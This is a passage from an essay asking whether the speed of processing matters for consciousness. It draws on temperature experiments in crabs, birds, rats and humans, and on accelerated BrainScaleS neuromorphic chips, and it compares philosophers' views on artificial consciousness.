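On this hypothesis, a machine might be so fast that it doesn't need a conscious mind. Dennett worried instead that a machine might be too slow to have a mind.

The argument depends on what "fast" means. Farisco and colleagues give the wrong value for the speed of light. With the correct value, light is about 2.5 million times as fast as the fastest nerve impulses in their figures. Their value gives a ratio of 250 million, which may be the source of their estimate of eight orders of magnitude. They also say that signals on a standard circuit board travel at about half the speed of light, which makes those signals about 1.25 million times as fast as the fastest nerve impulses.

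Even the corrected ratio describes how fast signals travel, not how fast a system processes information. A transistor in an ordinary processor can switch billions of times a second, while neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times, so on that measure the computer is about ten million times faster. But a brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons working at once, each with about $10^4$ connections. If each connection carried one signal a second, the total would be $10^{15}$ signals a second, and a single high-end AI chip now performs roughly that many arithmetic operations a second. If a signal and an operation are comparable, the brain and the chip do nearly the same amount of processing, although the difference in signal speed is still huge.

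Farisco and colleagues say that in chess a computer can test millions of possibilities while a person can test only a few. This example shows that a person's conscious search is limited, but not that the brain as a whole processes little information. Much of what a brain does in parallel, such as recognising a face, happens without any feeling of effort.

Even if machines can do without conscious integration, it doesn't follow that they lack it. Someone with a calculator doesn't need to multiply in their head, but may do so anyway. Evolution tends to remove abilities that take energy to maintain and no longer help an animal, as it did with sight in many cave fish, but this takes generations of selection, and an engineer who copies a brain may copy features that the copy doesn't need. Farisco and colleagues say that consciousness may not be necessary for certain AI tasks, but they don't rule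 out that artificial systems could be conscious in some other way. They have a separate reason for doubting that current systems have experiences, which is that these systems can't attach felt value to information, and that reason would apply to a slow machine too.

The argument is weakest against an accelerated copy of a brain. Unlike a chess program, which is fast but has a different design, the copy would have the brain's design, including all its bottlenecks. If people can hold only a few things in mind at once, the copy would have the same limit. A signal that takes about 300 milliseconds to reach consciousness in a person would take 0.3 milliseconds to reach the corresponding stage in a copy running a thousand times faster. The copy could do more thinking between events in the outside world, but it would still think by bringing information together and broadcasting it.

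Farisco and colleagues mention that artificial models can develop new properties under the right constraints, which suggests a way to test part of their hypothesis. Researchers could limit a network's memory, or its time for each task, and see whether its parts begin to share information in the way that Farisco and colleagues associate with consciousness. The test could show whether scarcity produces integration, but not whether the network feels anything. The limits would have to be tight relative to the task, so a very fast network with a hard enough task should show the same effect as a slow network with an easier one.

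## What happens when the rates in a living brain change?

Warming or cooling a living brain changes the speed of nearly all its processes at once, although nobody can make every process run faster by the same factor. Temperature therefore gives researchers a crude way to test the role of speed using Searle's method for finding the causes of consciousness. They can warm or chill parts of an animal's brain, and accidents and heart surgery provide some evidence about people.

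Physiologists describe the effect of temperature with a number called $Q_{10}$, the factor by which a rate rises when the temperature rises by 10 °C. If a process runs at rate $R_1$ at temperature $T_1$ and at rate $R_2$ at temperature $T_2$, then

$$Q_{10} = \left(\frac{R_2}{R_1}\right)^{10/(T_2-T_1)}$$

A process with a $Q_{10}$ of 2 runs twice as fast after ten degrees of warming and four times as fast after twenty. *Thermosensory Roles of G Protein‐Coupled Receptors and Other Cellular Factors in Animals* gives a range of 1 to 3 for typical processes in cells. Ion channels open and close with a $Q_{10}$ of 2.4 to 4, but their maximum conductance has a $Q_{10}$ of only 1.2 to 1.5. Warming is therefore a poor imitation of the high-conductance copy, in which gating rates and conductances rise by the same factor.

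In *Precise Temperature Compensation of Phase in a Rhythmic Motor Pattern* (2010), Tang, Goeritz and colleagues measured several of these values in a crab's nervous system. The table shows some of them, with the corresponding change between 7 and 23 °C. The last row is calculated from the Stokes-Einstein relation and textbook figures for the viscosity of water.

| Process | $Q_{10}$ | Increase from 7 to 23 °C |
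|---|---|---|
| Inactivation of a potassium current that delays firing | 3.78 | 8.4 times |
| Activation of an inward current that hastens firing | 3.36 | 7.0 times |
| Strength of the inhibitory current from other neurons | 2.29 | 3.8 times |
| Conductance of a neuron's membrane near rest | 1.56 | 2.0 times |
| Diffusion of a small molecule in water | 1.35 | 1.6 times |

Suppose that at 7 °C a current takes 80 milliseconds to inactivate and the membrane's time constant is 20 milliseconds. (These durations are invented, but the $Q_{10}$ values are the crab's.) The voltage then settles four times faster than the current shuts off. At 23 °C, inactivation takes about 9.5 milliseconds. The membrane's conductance only doubles, so its time constant falls to about 10 milliseconds. The current now shuts off while the voltage is still changing. Warming has made both processes faster, but it has also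 changed the ratio of their durations from four to one to about one to one.

### A crab's stomach at different temperatures

Because these values are so unequal, a few degrees of warming might disrupt any circuit that depends on timing. Tang and colleagues in Eve Marder's laboratory tested this on the stomatogastric ganglion of the crab *Cancer borealis*, a cluster of about 30 neurons that controls the animal's stomach. In one of its rhythms, a pacemaker group fires first, then a neuron called LP, and then a group called PY. The circuit keeps producing this rhythm after researchers remove it from the crab and pin it in a dish of saline.

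Tang and colleagues warmed seven of these preparations from 7 to 23 °C. The rhythm sped up about fourfold, from 0.7 to 2.9 cycles a second, but the neurons kept their phases. A neuron's phase is its delay from the start of the cycle divided by the cycle's length. For example, a neuron that starts firing 40 per cent of the way through the cycle would start after about 570 milliseconds at 7 °C and after about 140 milliseconds at 23 °C. When they rescaled the voltage recordings so that each cycle had the same length, the cold and warm traces nearly coincided. The warm trace is therefore close to the fast copy $V(kt)$ from the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, with $k$ at about 4.

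The circuit manages this partly because processes with opposite effects speed up by similar amounts. After the pacemaker group inhibits LP, one current makes it fire sooner and another delays it. Warming strengthens and accelerates both currents. Schapiro, Rittenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Ih Block Reveals Separation of Timescales in Pyloric Rhythm Response*, used caesium to block the first current. LP then fired earlier in the cycle than usual, and earlier still as they warmed the preparation from 11 to 21 °C. The rhythm's $Q_{10}$ also fell, from about 1.75 to 1.35.

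Computer models suggest that this kind of coordination is hard to achieve. Tang and colleagues built 1,270 model neurons that all fired in regular bursts at 23.5 °C, then gave every gate a $Q_{10}$ of 2 and left the maximum conductances unchanged. Only 60.5 per cent of the models kept bursting at every temperature from 7 °C up and sped up steadily as they warmed. So giving all the gates the same $Q_{10}$ isn't enough, because the conductances matter too. Results from a separate set of 1,304 models of LP suggested that phase would hold best if every current had a $Q_{10}$ of about 2.3, the same as the rhythm itself, which would be almost a uniform speed-up.

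*Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit* describes a model of the whole rhythm with 31 maximum conductances and 24 separate $Q_{10}$ values. Some combinations of these values keep the phases steady, but the chance of finding one at random is practically zero, so the modellers used an optimisation method. Crabs have been under selection pressure for such combinations, since in summer a crab in shallow water can experience temperatures from 8 to 24 °C in a single day.

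Later experiments in Marder's laboratory found that the rhythm becomes irregular or stops if the ganglion gets too hot. The temperature at which this happens differs from crab to crab, and the rhythm recovers when the ganglion cools. The failure could mean that the processes have become too fast or that they have lost their coordination. *Neuromodulation to the Rescue* favours the second explanation. In the crustaceans it discusses, chemical signals from outside the circuit can restore rhythms that warming has disrupted. The circuit is still warm when the rhythm returns, so the temperature alone can't have made the rhythm impossible.

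Heat can also stop individual spikes. *Thermal block of action potentials is primarily due to voltage-dependent potassium currents* attributes this mainly to the potassium currents that normally end a spike. In a hot nerve, potassium can start flowing out before the voltage has fully risen.

These experiments show that a living circuit can keep its pattern while its absolute rates change fourfold, and that the pattern depends on how those rates relate to each other. The experiments concern function, and few people would claim that a stomach ganglion in a dish feels anything.

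### Slow songs and slow clocks

Cooling only one part of a brain changes that part's speed relative to everything else. In *Using temperature to analyse temporal dynamics in the songbird motor pathway*, Long and Fee (2008) did this in zebra finches by placing a small electrical cooler over HVC, a forebrain region that helps control singing. A male finch repeats a motif that lasts between half a second and a second. Each syllable in the motif lasts about a tenth of a second, and parts of the sound change within a hundredth of a second.

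All ten birds sang more slowly, with motifs lasting 17 to 45 per cent longer, but their songs otherwise sounded almost the same. The details within syllables, the intervals between syllables and the intervals between motifs all stretched by about 3 per cent per degree of cooling. The silent gaps stretched slightly more than the syllables. Long and Fee suggest that HVC neurons activate one another in a chain, so cooling adds a small delay at each step.

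By extrapolation, ten degrees of cooling would lengthen a motif by about 28 per cent, a $Q_{10}$ of about 1.3. This is far below the usual value for channel gating, possibly because part of the delay arises in regions that stayed warm.

Long and Fee also cooled a second region, called RA, which receives signals from HVC and passes them on towards the muscles. They cooled it by as much as 10 °C, which in anaesthetised birds cut the spontaneous firing of its neurons by a factor of 2.5. Unlike cooling HVC, this left the song's timing unchanged, once they had allowed for some cold reaching HVC. Ion channels in RA must have worked more slowly without slowing the behaviour that RA helps to produce. Someone who ties experience to the speed of ion channels would therefore have to say which channels matter and what they contribute.

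Brain temperature also varies naturally. Aronov and Fee (2012), in *Natural Changes in Brain Temperature Underlie Variations in Song Tempo*, found that a male finch's brain warms when he meets a female, and that this largely explains why he sings faster to her than when alone.

*Temperature Induced Syllable Breaking Unveils Nonlinearly Interacting Timescales in Birdsong Motor Pathway* reports that in seven male canaries, syllables stretched as HVC cooled by up to 5 °C. Further cooling increased the mismatch between HVC and other regions, and many syllables broke into shorter pieces, as did the pulses of air pressure that produced them. HVC was still working, but apparently too slowly for the rest of the system to follow in the usual way.

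Monteiro, Rodrigues and colleagues (2023), in *Using temperature to analyze the neural basis of a time-based decision*, used the method to study how rats judge time. They trained rats to go to one side if the interval between two tones was shorter than 1.5 seconds, and to the other if it was longer. They then changed the temperature of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions. In one group of six rats, they cooled it by about 2.7 or 5.1 °C, or warmed it by 1.5 °C.

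The rats judged more of the intervals to be short after cooling, especially after the larger drop in temperature, and more to be long after warming. Their movements didn't slow down and speed up in the same way, so the cold hadn't simply made them sluggish. In anaesthetised rats, the same temperatures stretched or compressed the pattern of activity across the striatum. It seems that the striatum goes through a sequence of states, and that the rat judges the interval by how far the sequence has got.

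This is a small, real version of the fast brain in the ordinary room. The rat makes mistakes because its striatum runs at a different speed from the tones. If the tones slowed down with the striatum, the rat should judge them correctly. But its choice doesn't show how long the interval felt to it, or whether the interval felt like anything.

### Counting seconds with a fever

People can at least describe their experience. In the early 1930s, the physiologist Hudson Hoagland asked his feverish wife to count to 60 at what felt like one number per second. A graph of her results in Wearden (2016), *The Psychology of Time Perception*, shows that she finished sooner when her temperature was higher. Hoagland concluded that people judge time by a chemical process in the brain. If that process had a $Q_{10}$ of 3, a 2 °C fever would make someone finish a 60-second count in about 48 seconds.

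Wearden and Penton-Voak (1995), in *Feeling the heat*, reviewed experiments on body temperature and timing published between 1927 and 1993. In almost all of them, subjective time ran faster when people were hotter than normal. It ran slower when they were colder, but few researchers had tested this. Wearden and Penton-Voak suggest that heat probably works by making people more aroused, meaning alert or agitated, and they don't endorse Hoagland's explanation.

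A later experiment has the same problem. For *Core body temperature speeds up temporal processing and choice behavior under deadlines* (2019), van Maanen, van der Mijn and colleagues taught 29 men to reproduce an interval of one second by pressing a button twice. The men then sat up to their necks in water at either 36 or 38 °C for an hour, or until their core temperature reached 38.5 °C. By the end of the hotter bath, they were leaving less time between the two presses. Their hearts were also beating faster, and many of them found the session hard. They may have pressed early because they felt that a whole second had passed, or because they wanted the session to end.

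Cooling would be a better test, since it should slow a chemical clock without increasing arousal, but the results are unclear. *An Endogenous Metric for the Perception of Short Temporal Intervals*, a thesis, describes an experiment in which twelve men wore a water-cooled helmet. Their time estimates changed even in the placebo condition, which made the effect of the cold hard to isolate. The thesis rejects the idea that subjective time simply follows body temperature.

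The rat experiment partly makes up for this, because warming a few millimetres of striatum is unlikely to have the general effects of a hot bath. Monteiro and colleagues also cite work that used temperature to find a part of the human motor cortex that controls how fast people speak. Chemical speed probably affects human timing, but researchers can't yet say how much of the fever effect it explains.

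Hines, Poulter and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency matters*, connect subjective time with the theta rhythm of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. This rhythm gets faster as temperature rises. When a rat approaches a fork in a maze, neurons in its hippocampus can represent the left and right paths on alternate theta cycles, each lasting about an eighth of a second. Hines and colleagues suggest that one cycle may be one "cognitive moment". If human experience comes in similar moments, a warmer brain would fit more of them into each second. The content of each moment could stay the same. The absolute rate would then determine how much experience a person has per second, but not whether they have any.

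Judging a duration is also different from having an experience. Someone can misjudge how long a toothache lasted without being wrong about the pain.

### Losing consciousness in the cold

Cold affects consciousness as well as judgements about time. According to *Physiological Changes in Subjects Exposed to Accidental Hypothermia*, volunteers may become less conscious as their core temperature approaches 33.5 °C, and most people lose consciousness at 30 °C. The staging system in *Accidental hypothermia–an update* places unconsciousness below 28 °C.

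This is probably the best evidence that experience has a minimum speed. With a $Q_{10}$ of 3, ion channels at 30 °C open and close at a little under half their normal rate. One could propose that human experience stops around that point because the channels have become too slow.

But cold also changes the relative rates. If conductances have a $Q_{10}$ of 1.35, they fall by only about a fifth between 37 and 30 °C, while gating rates fall by more than half. Cold also affects breathing and the heart. In a study of 114 cases of accidental hypothermia, Barrow and Ives (2022) found that every patient who had a cardiac arrest had first shown some loss of consciousness. An unconscious person at 28 °C may have slow ion channels, badly coordinated neurons and too little blood reaching the brain, and we can't tell from temperature alone which of these is responsible.

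The temperature at which people lose consciousness also varies a good deal. *A Rare Case of a Patient Being Alert and Communicative* describes someone who could still talk with severe hypothermia, a core temperature below 28 °C. People's ion channels presumably respond to cold in much the same way, so if experience simply required a certain gating rate, we would expect people to lose consciousness at more similar temperatures.

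### Stopping a brain and restarting it

Surgeons sometimes cool patients much further. To repair the main artery near the heart, they may have to stop the circulation completely, which would quickly damage a warm brain. They therefore first cool the patient to about 20 °C or below, a technique called deep hypothermic circulatory arrest. *Hypothermia during Surgical Treatment of Type A Aortic Dissection* estimates that surgeons can then safely stop the circulation for 20 to 30 minutes.

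In many patients, cooling makes the brain's electrical activity disappear. *Brief review on systematic hypothermia for the protection of central nervous system* gives the average temperature at which this happens as 17.5 °C, measured at the back of the nose. Patients differ widely, and one study found that doctors would have to cool them to 12.7 °C to stop this activity in more than 95 per cent of cases. The activity returns as the patient warms up. In the surgery that *Quantitative Electroencephalography Monitoring in Type A Aortic Dissection Surgery* describes, it eventually became as continuous as before.

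Ross, Jan and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, looked for signs of experience during the operation. They studied 36 patients, whose lowest temperatures averaged 19.7 °C. While circulation was stopped, a tablet displayed pictures and headphones played the words "apple", "pear" and "banana". Only nine patients had usable brain recordings. Six of the recordings were flat during the arrest, and three contained slow delta waves, which also occur in deep sleep.

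None of the 35 patients interviewed afterwards remembered the pictures or the words. Three named the right fruits when asked for the first three that came to mind, and three had other memories, such as a conversation with God or a nurse trying to take blood. Ross and colleagues think that some patients may have had a degree of consciousness. The evidence for this is weak, because apples, pears and bananas are among the first fruits many people would name, and the other memories could come from before or after the arrest. But a failure to remember doesn't show that a patient felt nothing. The patients were also under anaesthetic, so we can't attribute their unconsciousness to the cold alone.

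The brain's use of oxygen has a textbook $Q_{10}$ of about 2.3, so at 17.5 °C its chemistry would run at about a fifth of the normal rate. If everything in the brain had slowed together, its electrical activity should have continued at a fifth of its normal speed, but it stopped. The crab's rhythm slows by nearly as much between 23 and 7 °C and keeps its pattern. This suggests that the human brain falls silent because its parts no longer work together, not because a fivefold slowdown is too much for any nervous system. Human neurons have faced little selection for $Q_{10}$ values that match at 17 °C.

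The operation also provides a human case of the interrupted process, for which frozen embryos were only suggestive evidence. A patient's brain can be electrically silent for many minutes, and the patient can still wake up with their memories and personality. So the brain's electrical dynamics don't have to be continuous for a person to have experiences afterwards. Seth could correctly reply that the patient's cells stay alive throughout, since cooling slows metabolism without stopping it.

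### How far temperature can go

Other animals are active at temperatures that would leave a person unconscious. Some Antarctic fish live in water at about −1.9 °C, while desert iguanas prefer a body temperature of around 40 °C. A process with a $Q_{10}$ of 2.3 would run about 33 times faster in the iguana than in the fish. The actual difference is probably smaller, because each animal's proteins have evolved to suit its own temperature. Swordfish speed up their own nervous tissue with an organ that heats their eyes and brain, and a warm retina can follow much faster flicker than a cold one.

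Nobody knows for certain that any of these animals has experiences, though the case for fish and lizards is much stronger than the case for a crab's stomach ganglion. If a fish at −1.9 °C can feel pain, experience doesn't require the rates found in a human brain at 37 °C. Someone who believes that experience requires a certain absolute speed would then have to allow a wide range of speeds, but could still hold that a thousandfold speed-up falls outside it.

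Changing the temperature can't settle that question. The crab's rhythm changes speed by a factor of four, far short of 1,000. With a $Q_{10}$ of 3, ion channels would need about 63 degrees of warming to work a thousand times faster, which would take a human brain from 37 °C to the boiling point of water. Small molecules would diffuse only about three times faster, and the proteins that form the channels would unfold long before the brain reached that temperature.

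## What would an accelerated analog circuit lack?

Electronic circuits that follow neuron equations already run a thousand times faster than nervous tissue, a speedup that warming the tissue can't produce. A group at Heidelberg University builds such circuits for its BrainScaleS systems, which are neuromorphic, meaning that the hardware is modelled on a nervous system. The first version, BrainScaleS-1, has its neuron circuits on whole silicon wafers. *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017) gives its speed as 10,000 times that of biology, and *The Operating System of the Neuromorphic BrainScaleS-1 System* (2020) gives a range of 1,000 to 10,000. A BrainScaleS-2 chip has 512 neuron circuits and 131,072 synapse circuits. *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system* (Ilmberger and Schemmel, 2025) gives its default speed as 1,000 times that of biology. At that speed, a day of neural activity takes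 about a minute and a half, and the 25 years of human brain development would take nine days.

Digital machines can also simulate neural tissue faster than real time. *Synapse Loss Estimation for the BrainScaleS Wafer-scale Neuromorphic System* (2026) cites a review by Senk and colleagues of the competition to do this for a small piece of cortex, which includes ordinary processors and graphics chips. BrainScaleS differs from those machines in how it arrives at its voltages.

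### How the circuit works

A conventional simulation calculates a neuron's voltage at one moment, uses the result to calculate it at the next, and so on. The Heidelberg engineers don't integrate the equations numerically. As *Verification and Design Methods for the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic Hardware System* (2020) explains, they build a physical system that behaves as the equations require. Billaudelle, Weis and colleagues (2022), in *An accurate and flexible analog emulation of AdEx neuron dynamics in silicon*, describe the circuit for one BrainScaleS-2 neuron. Its main equation is simpler than Hodgkin and Huxley's:

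$$C\frac{dV}{dt} = -g_l\,(V-E_l) + g_l\,\Delta_T\,e^{(V-V_T)/\Delta_T} - w + I$$

$C$ is the capacitance of a physical capacitor that represents the membrane, and $V$ is the voltage across it. The term with $E_l$ is the leak, a current from an amplifier that pulls $V$ back towards its resting value. The exponential term represents the opening of sodium channels. It grows steeply as $V$ passes $V_T$, and $\Delta_T$ sets how abruptly this happens. The current $w$ opposes firing. It builds up slowly while the voltage is high and jumps by a fixed amount after every spike, so a neuron that has just fired several times fires less readily. $I$ is the input.

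This equation replaces Hodgkin and Huxley's gating variables $m$, $h$ and $n$ with an exponential term and a reset rule. The chip therefore has no gating kinetics at any speed, though with suitable settings it reproduces several firing patterns of living neurons, including bursts and delayed firing. Other engineers have kept the gates. In 1991 Misha Mahowald and Rodney Douglas built a silicon neuron with separate circuits for the sodium and potassium currents. A transistor responds to a change of voltage almost instantly, so a designer who wants gates that lag behind the voltage, as real ones do, has to add more capacitors. In tissue, the lag comes from a protein changing shape.

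The circuit's time constant, like a membrane's, is its capacitance divided by its conductance. A textbook neuron might have a capacitance of 100 picofarads and a leak conductance of 10 nanosiemens, which gives 10 milliseconds. The chip's capacitor holds at most about 2.47 picofarads, so a time constant of 10 microseconds requires a conductance of about 250 nanosiemens. The circuit is 1,000 times faster than the neuron because it combines the changes in the low-capacitance and high-conductance copies, with about 40 times less capacitance and about 25 times more conductance.

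A membrane with a thousandth of the capacitance would have too few ions crossing it to make a smooth current. The mixture avoids this problem. About eight million electrons move when the chip's voltage swings by half a volt, compared with about 60 million ions when the textbook neuron's voltage swings by a tenth of a volt.

### One spike, in a brain and on a chip

Suppose neuron A makes neuron B fire. In a brain, A's spike travels along the axon as channels open one after another, transmitter crosses the gap, and ions flow into B. On the chip, the spike travels as a digital code that identifies A. A synapse circuit that responds to this code emits a short pulse of current, which is larger for a stronger connection. The pulse charges a wire, and the wire's capacitance makes the voltage fade over several microseconds. An amplifier turns this voltage into a current that charges B's capacitor.

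As B's voltage rises to near $V_T$, a single transistor begins to add current. This raises the voltage further, which increases the current, much as sodium channels do. When $V$ crosses a threshold, digital logic registers a spike, resets the voltage and sends out B's label. Nothing flows out of B the way potassium flows out of a neuron.

If the label has to reach another chip, it passes through FPGAs, digital chips that users can rewire. Ilmberger and Schemmel measured a total delay of 0.9 to 1.3 microseconds on a prototype with four chips. At 1,000 times biological speed, this corresponds to about a millisecond, a plausible delay between neurons. At 10,000 times, it would correspond to about ten milliseconds, as long as the membrane time constant of many neurons. Speeding up the neuron circuits doesn't speed up the links between chips, so here too acceleration can change the relative rates.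 Ilmberger and Schemmel point out that users can lower the speed factor, within limits, if the delay causes trouble.

A copy of a whole human brain is far out of reach. A fully equipped case will hold 24 chips, with about 12,000 neurons and three million synapse circuits. The $10^{15}$ connections of a human brain would require over seven billion chips. The FPGAs for each set of 24 use about 400 watts, so the total would be around 130 gigawatts, roughly twice Germany's average electricity consumption. Ilmberger and Schemmel attribute the system's low density largely to reused components, so better designs could reduce that figure considerably. Wiring also limits the size of a network. *Synapse Loss Estimation* calculates how large a network can be before some of its connections no longer fit on a BrainScaleS wafer, and how many connections are lost in denser networks. The argument about experience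 requires an imaginary chip that is big enough for a whole brain and keeps all of its connections.

### Real-time chips and a shared exponential

Carver Mead, the engineer who started this field in the 1980s, built chips that ran at about the speed of living neurons. He operated transistors in weak inversion, which means keeping the controlling voltage below the level at which a transistor normally counts as switched on. A small current still gets through, and it depends exponentially on that voltage. So does the fraction $p$ of a membrane's voltage-controlled channels that are open, as long as most of them are shut:

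$$I \propto e^{\kappa qV/k_BT} \qquad\qquad p \propto e^{zqV/k_BT}$$

Here $q$ is the charge of an electron, $k_BT$ is the thermal energy, $\kappa$ is around 0.7 for a typical transistor and $z$ is around 6 for the squid's sodium channels. The two formulas look alike because in both systems a voltage changes an energy difference, and thermal motion determines how many electrons, or how many channel proteins, end up on the other side. The current through the transistor rises by a factor of 2.7 for about every 37 millivolts. The same increase in open sodium channels takes only about 4 millivolts, because each channel protein has several charges that move together, while electrons cross the transistor's energy barrier one at a time.

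BrainScaleS mostly lacks this likeness. Its engineers operated the transistors above threshold to make the circuits more precise, according to *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015). The resulting large currents charge small capacitors within microseconds, so the circuits can't have the long time constants needed to interact with the world in real time.

The currents in a real-time chip in Mead's style obey the same exponential law as a neuron's channels, and for the same reason. Someone could on that basis consider it a better candidate for experience than an accelerated chip, but that would be a preference for a kind of process. The law doesn't determine a speed, because the factor in front of the exponential and the size of the capacitor can be almost anything. BrainScaleS-2, which runs 1,000 times faster than biology, uses one transistor in weak inversion for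 the exponential term of its equation. Billaudelle and colleagues found that the transistor reproduces the exponential over a thousandfold range of currents.

### What the chip leaves out

The chip does have some of what a neuron has. Godfrey-Smith says that spikes passing between cells are the brain activity easiest to transfer to a computer, where they can physically exist rather than only be described by a program. An analog chip also physically has the voltages below the spiking threshold. A membrane voltage comes from charge separated by an insulator, as does the voltage on a capacitor.

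The membrane voltage on the chip is a real voltage, but the chip would use another voltage to represent an ion concentration. An engineer could add a capacitor to each neuron circuit, raise its voltage a little with every spike, and have another circuit, standing for the ion pumps, lower it again. The capacitor's voltage could then weaken the next spike, as a change in sodium concentration does in a thin axon. The circuit would reproduce this effect without containing any sodium.

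Diffusing chemicals could also have a circuit. Suppose that a grid of resistors connects small capacitors, each of which leaks a little. If each resistor has resistance $r$, each capacitor has capacitance $c$ and each leak has conductance $g$, the voltage at node $i$ follows

$$c\,\frac{dV_i}{dt} = \sum_j \frac{V_j-V_i}{r} - g\,V_i$$

where the sum covers the neighbouring nodes. This is the equation for a substance that spreads and decays, in a version that divides space into small blocks. If the nodes stand for points a distance $a$ apart, the diffusion constant is $a^2/rc$. To copy nitric oxide at the rate that Santos and colleagues measured, with nodes 10 micrometres apart, $rc$ would have to be about 45 milliseconds. At 1,000 times that speed it would be 45 microseconds, which a capacitor of one picofarad and a resistor of 45 million ohms would provide.

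Viscosity limits diffusion in tissue but not in the grid, so the copied nitric oxide would spread exactly the right distance. The copy would be coarse, though, because about a thousand synapses in mouse cortex would have to share each node. A three-dimensional grid would also be awkward to build on a flat chip. Electric charge would spread through the grid, so the circuit would have a kind of diffusion but no chemistry.

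Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, feed neurons and clear away neurotransmitter and excess potassium. Much of what they do takes seconds or longer. The longest time constants that Billaudelle and colleagues measured on BrainScaleS-2 were a little under a millisecond, equivalent to a little under a second in biological time. Slower processes would need larger capacitors, or they could run on the chip's two digital processors, which already handle some forms of learning. The processors would calculate what glia do, so by Godfrey-Smith's distinction, the chip would only represent that activity.

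Engineers could come closer to supplying the electric fields between cells than anything else the chip lacks. The chip's designers let its neurons interact only through the labels. Engineers could also connect neighbouring neuron circuits through a sheet of resistors, as Mahowald and Mead did in an artificial retina, where each point responded to the average brightness around it. The voltages in the sheet would be physically present, depend on the chip's layout, and could affect when neurons fired. This would be close to the hardware Godfrey-Smith asks for, but he also wants a membrane-like part at each node. A capacitor resembles a membrane electrically but has no channels, and he doesn't say how close the resemblance has to be.

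No additional circuit would make the chip repair itself. Billaudelle and colleagues describe something that looks a little like upkeep. Because transistors vary, automatic routines measure each neuron and adjust its 16 bias currents and eight voltages until it behaves as intended. The chip stores these settings as charge on capacitors, and the charge leaks away, so it needs constant refreshing. But the chip doesn't make any of the parts that do the refreshing. An engineer could also give each neuron a small store of energy and let it fall silent when the store ran out. If that store really powered the neuron, the neuron would have a real need for energy, but it would still not produce itself.

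### Slowing the same chip to biological speed

The chip can't run as slowly as living tissue. Its longest membrane time constant is 915 microseconds, about 11 times too short for a neuron with a time constant of 10 milliseconds. The slow current $w$ sets a tighter limit. In neurons it often lasts around 100 milliseconds, but the chip's longest value is 853 microseconds, so the circuit can't go below about 117 times biological speed without changing the proportions between its time constants. These limits come only from the sizes of the components. If every capacitor were a thousand times larger, and the digital links and input pulses were slowed to match, the same transistors could carry the same currents and every process would take a thousand times as long.

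This gives a test for any view that denies experience to the fast chip. If the view would deny experience to the slow chip for the same reason, the objection is to the kind of process, not to its rate. Applying the test requires some inference. Christian de Weerd notes in a 2026 report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities that biological naturalists have mostly argued against consciousness in conventional AI, and that few have discussed systematically which unconventional machines would qualify as conscious. The table assumes a brain-sized chip of the present design, without the additions described above.

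| View | What it requires | Does the fast chip have it? | Would slowing the chip change the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | the brain's fine-grained organisation | only if the equations capture enough detail | no |
| Dennett, on minds and not on felt experience | keeping pace with the world | only in a world that runs equally fast | yes |
| Searle | the brain's power to cause experience | unknown | unknown, but he gives no reason to expect it |
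| Seth | life | no | no |
| Godfrey-Smith in 2016 | living activity | no | no |
| Godfrey-Smith in 2026 | spikes combined with large-scale rhythms | spikes, but not the right kind of rhythm | no |
| Sacks and colleagues | an inrush of positive ions | no | no |
| Block's suggestion | electrical and chemical signals by turns | no | no |
| Milinkovic and Aru | mixed continuous and discrete processes in a system without separate levels | the mixture, but its levels are separate | no |
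| Cao, on mental functions | fine-grained functions, including chemical ones | no | partly, since the chip could keep time with a body |
| An invented view about absolute rates | the speed of living tissue | no | yes |

Apart from the invented view, Dennett's is the only one whose verdict clearly changes, and on his view speeding up the world would work as well as slowing the chip. *Closed-loop experiments on the BrainScaleS-2 architecture* (Schreiber, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2020) describes three small examples of a faster world, in which a network on the chip and the environment it acts in both run several orders of magnitude faster than their biological counterparts.

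The entry for Milinkovic and Aru is the most debatable. The chip combines smoothly varying voltages with discrete spikes, as they require, and learning changes its connections. But its designers deliberately separated the neuron circuits from the digital network that carries spikes, and either could be replaced without redesigning the other. A chip with resistor sheets and real energy limits might meet their requirements better, and would meet them equally well at either speed.

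The slow chip has real counterparts, since real-time chips have existed for decades. If biological speed mattered much, one would expect biological naturalists to prefer them. Seth cites work in Mead's tradition when he discusses neuromorphic hardware, and he thinks artificial consciousness becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains, but he doesn't mention running at the brain's speed as a way for them to do so.

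### The case for neuromorphic consciousness

Benitez, Pennartz and Senn argue in *The conductor model of consciousness, our neuromorphic twins, and the human-AI deal* that neuromorphic hardware could overcome most in-principle objections to artificial consciousness. Critics object that computers are digital, separate memory from processing and are made of the wrong material. Neuromorphic chips are increasingly analog and store what they learn in their connections, and future ones might use flexible carbon materials that behave more like tissue.

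Benitez and colleagues mention in passing that silicon neurons can run orders of magnitude faster than living ones, but they don't treat this as an objection to consciousness in such neurons. One of the papers they cite for the speed difference is Billaudelle, Stradmann and colleagues (2019), *Versatile emulation of spiking neural networks on an accelerated neuromorphic substrate*, which reports the first BrainScaleS-2 experiments and has Senn among its authors.

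Their central thought experiment updates Chalmers's replacement story. The philosopher Thomas Fuchs had objected that chips are so unlike neurons that an engineer couldn't faithfully replace even one neuron. Benitez and colleagues imagine a baby with a brain disorder that impairs movement and speech. Doctors give the child a soft neuromorphic implant that receives signals from the limbs, the speech muscles, a pair of smart glasses and earpieces. The implant stimulates the child's muscles and learns to anticipate what the child is trying to say and do. It also measures blood sugar, which affects its own energy supply, and tries to predict the child's feelings. Engineers then copy what many such implants have learned and use it to build a complete artificial brain for a robot. Benitez and colleagues say that if every piece of that brain could take part in producing a patient's conscious experience,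 there is no reason why the whole couldn't be conscious.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because a device can help produce an experience without being part of what has the experience. A cochlear implant lets a deaf person hear by stimulating the auditory nerve, but few people think the implant itself hears anything. To draw the conclusion, we would need some way to tell whether the chip had taken over part of the child's experience or only sent useful signals to the child's brain. Benitez and colleagues concede that the subjective quality of experience remains inaccessible from the outside.

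The story partly addresses Fuchs's complaint, since a chip that learns alongside a brain doesn't have to match each neuron in advance. While the implant is helping the child, it has to work in real time, so an accelerated chip would need buffers. Once engineers have copied the result into a robot, they could run it 1,000 times faster in a suitably fast world without contradicting the story. But its neurons would never have taken part in anyone's experience at that speed, so one would need a separate argument that the change of speed made no difference.

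To judge whether such a machine is conscious, Benitez and colleagues propose an extended Turing test. The original test considers only behaviour. Theirs also has examiners look inside for certain circuits:

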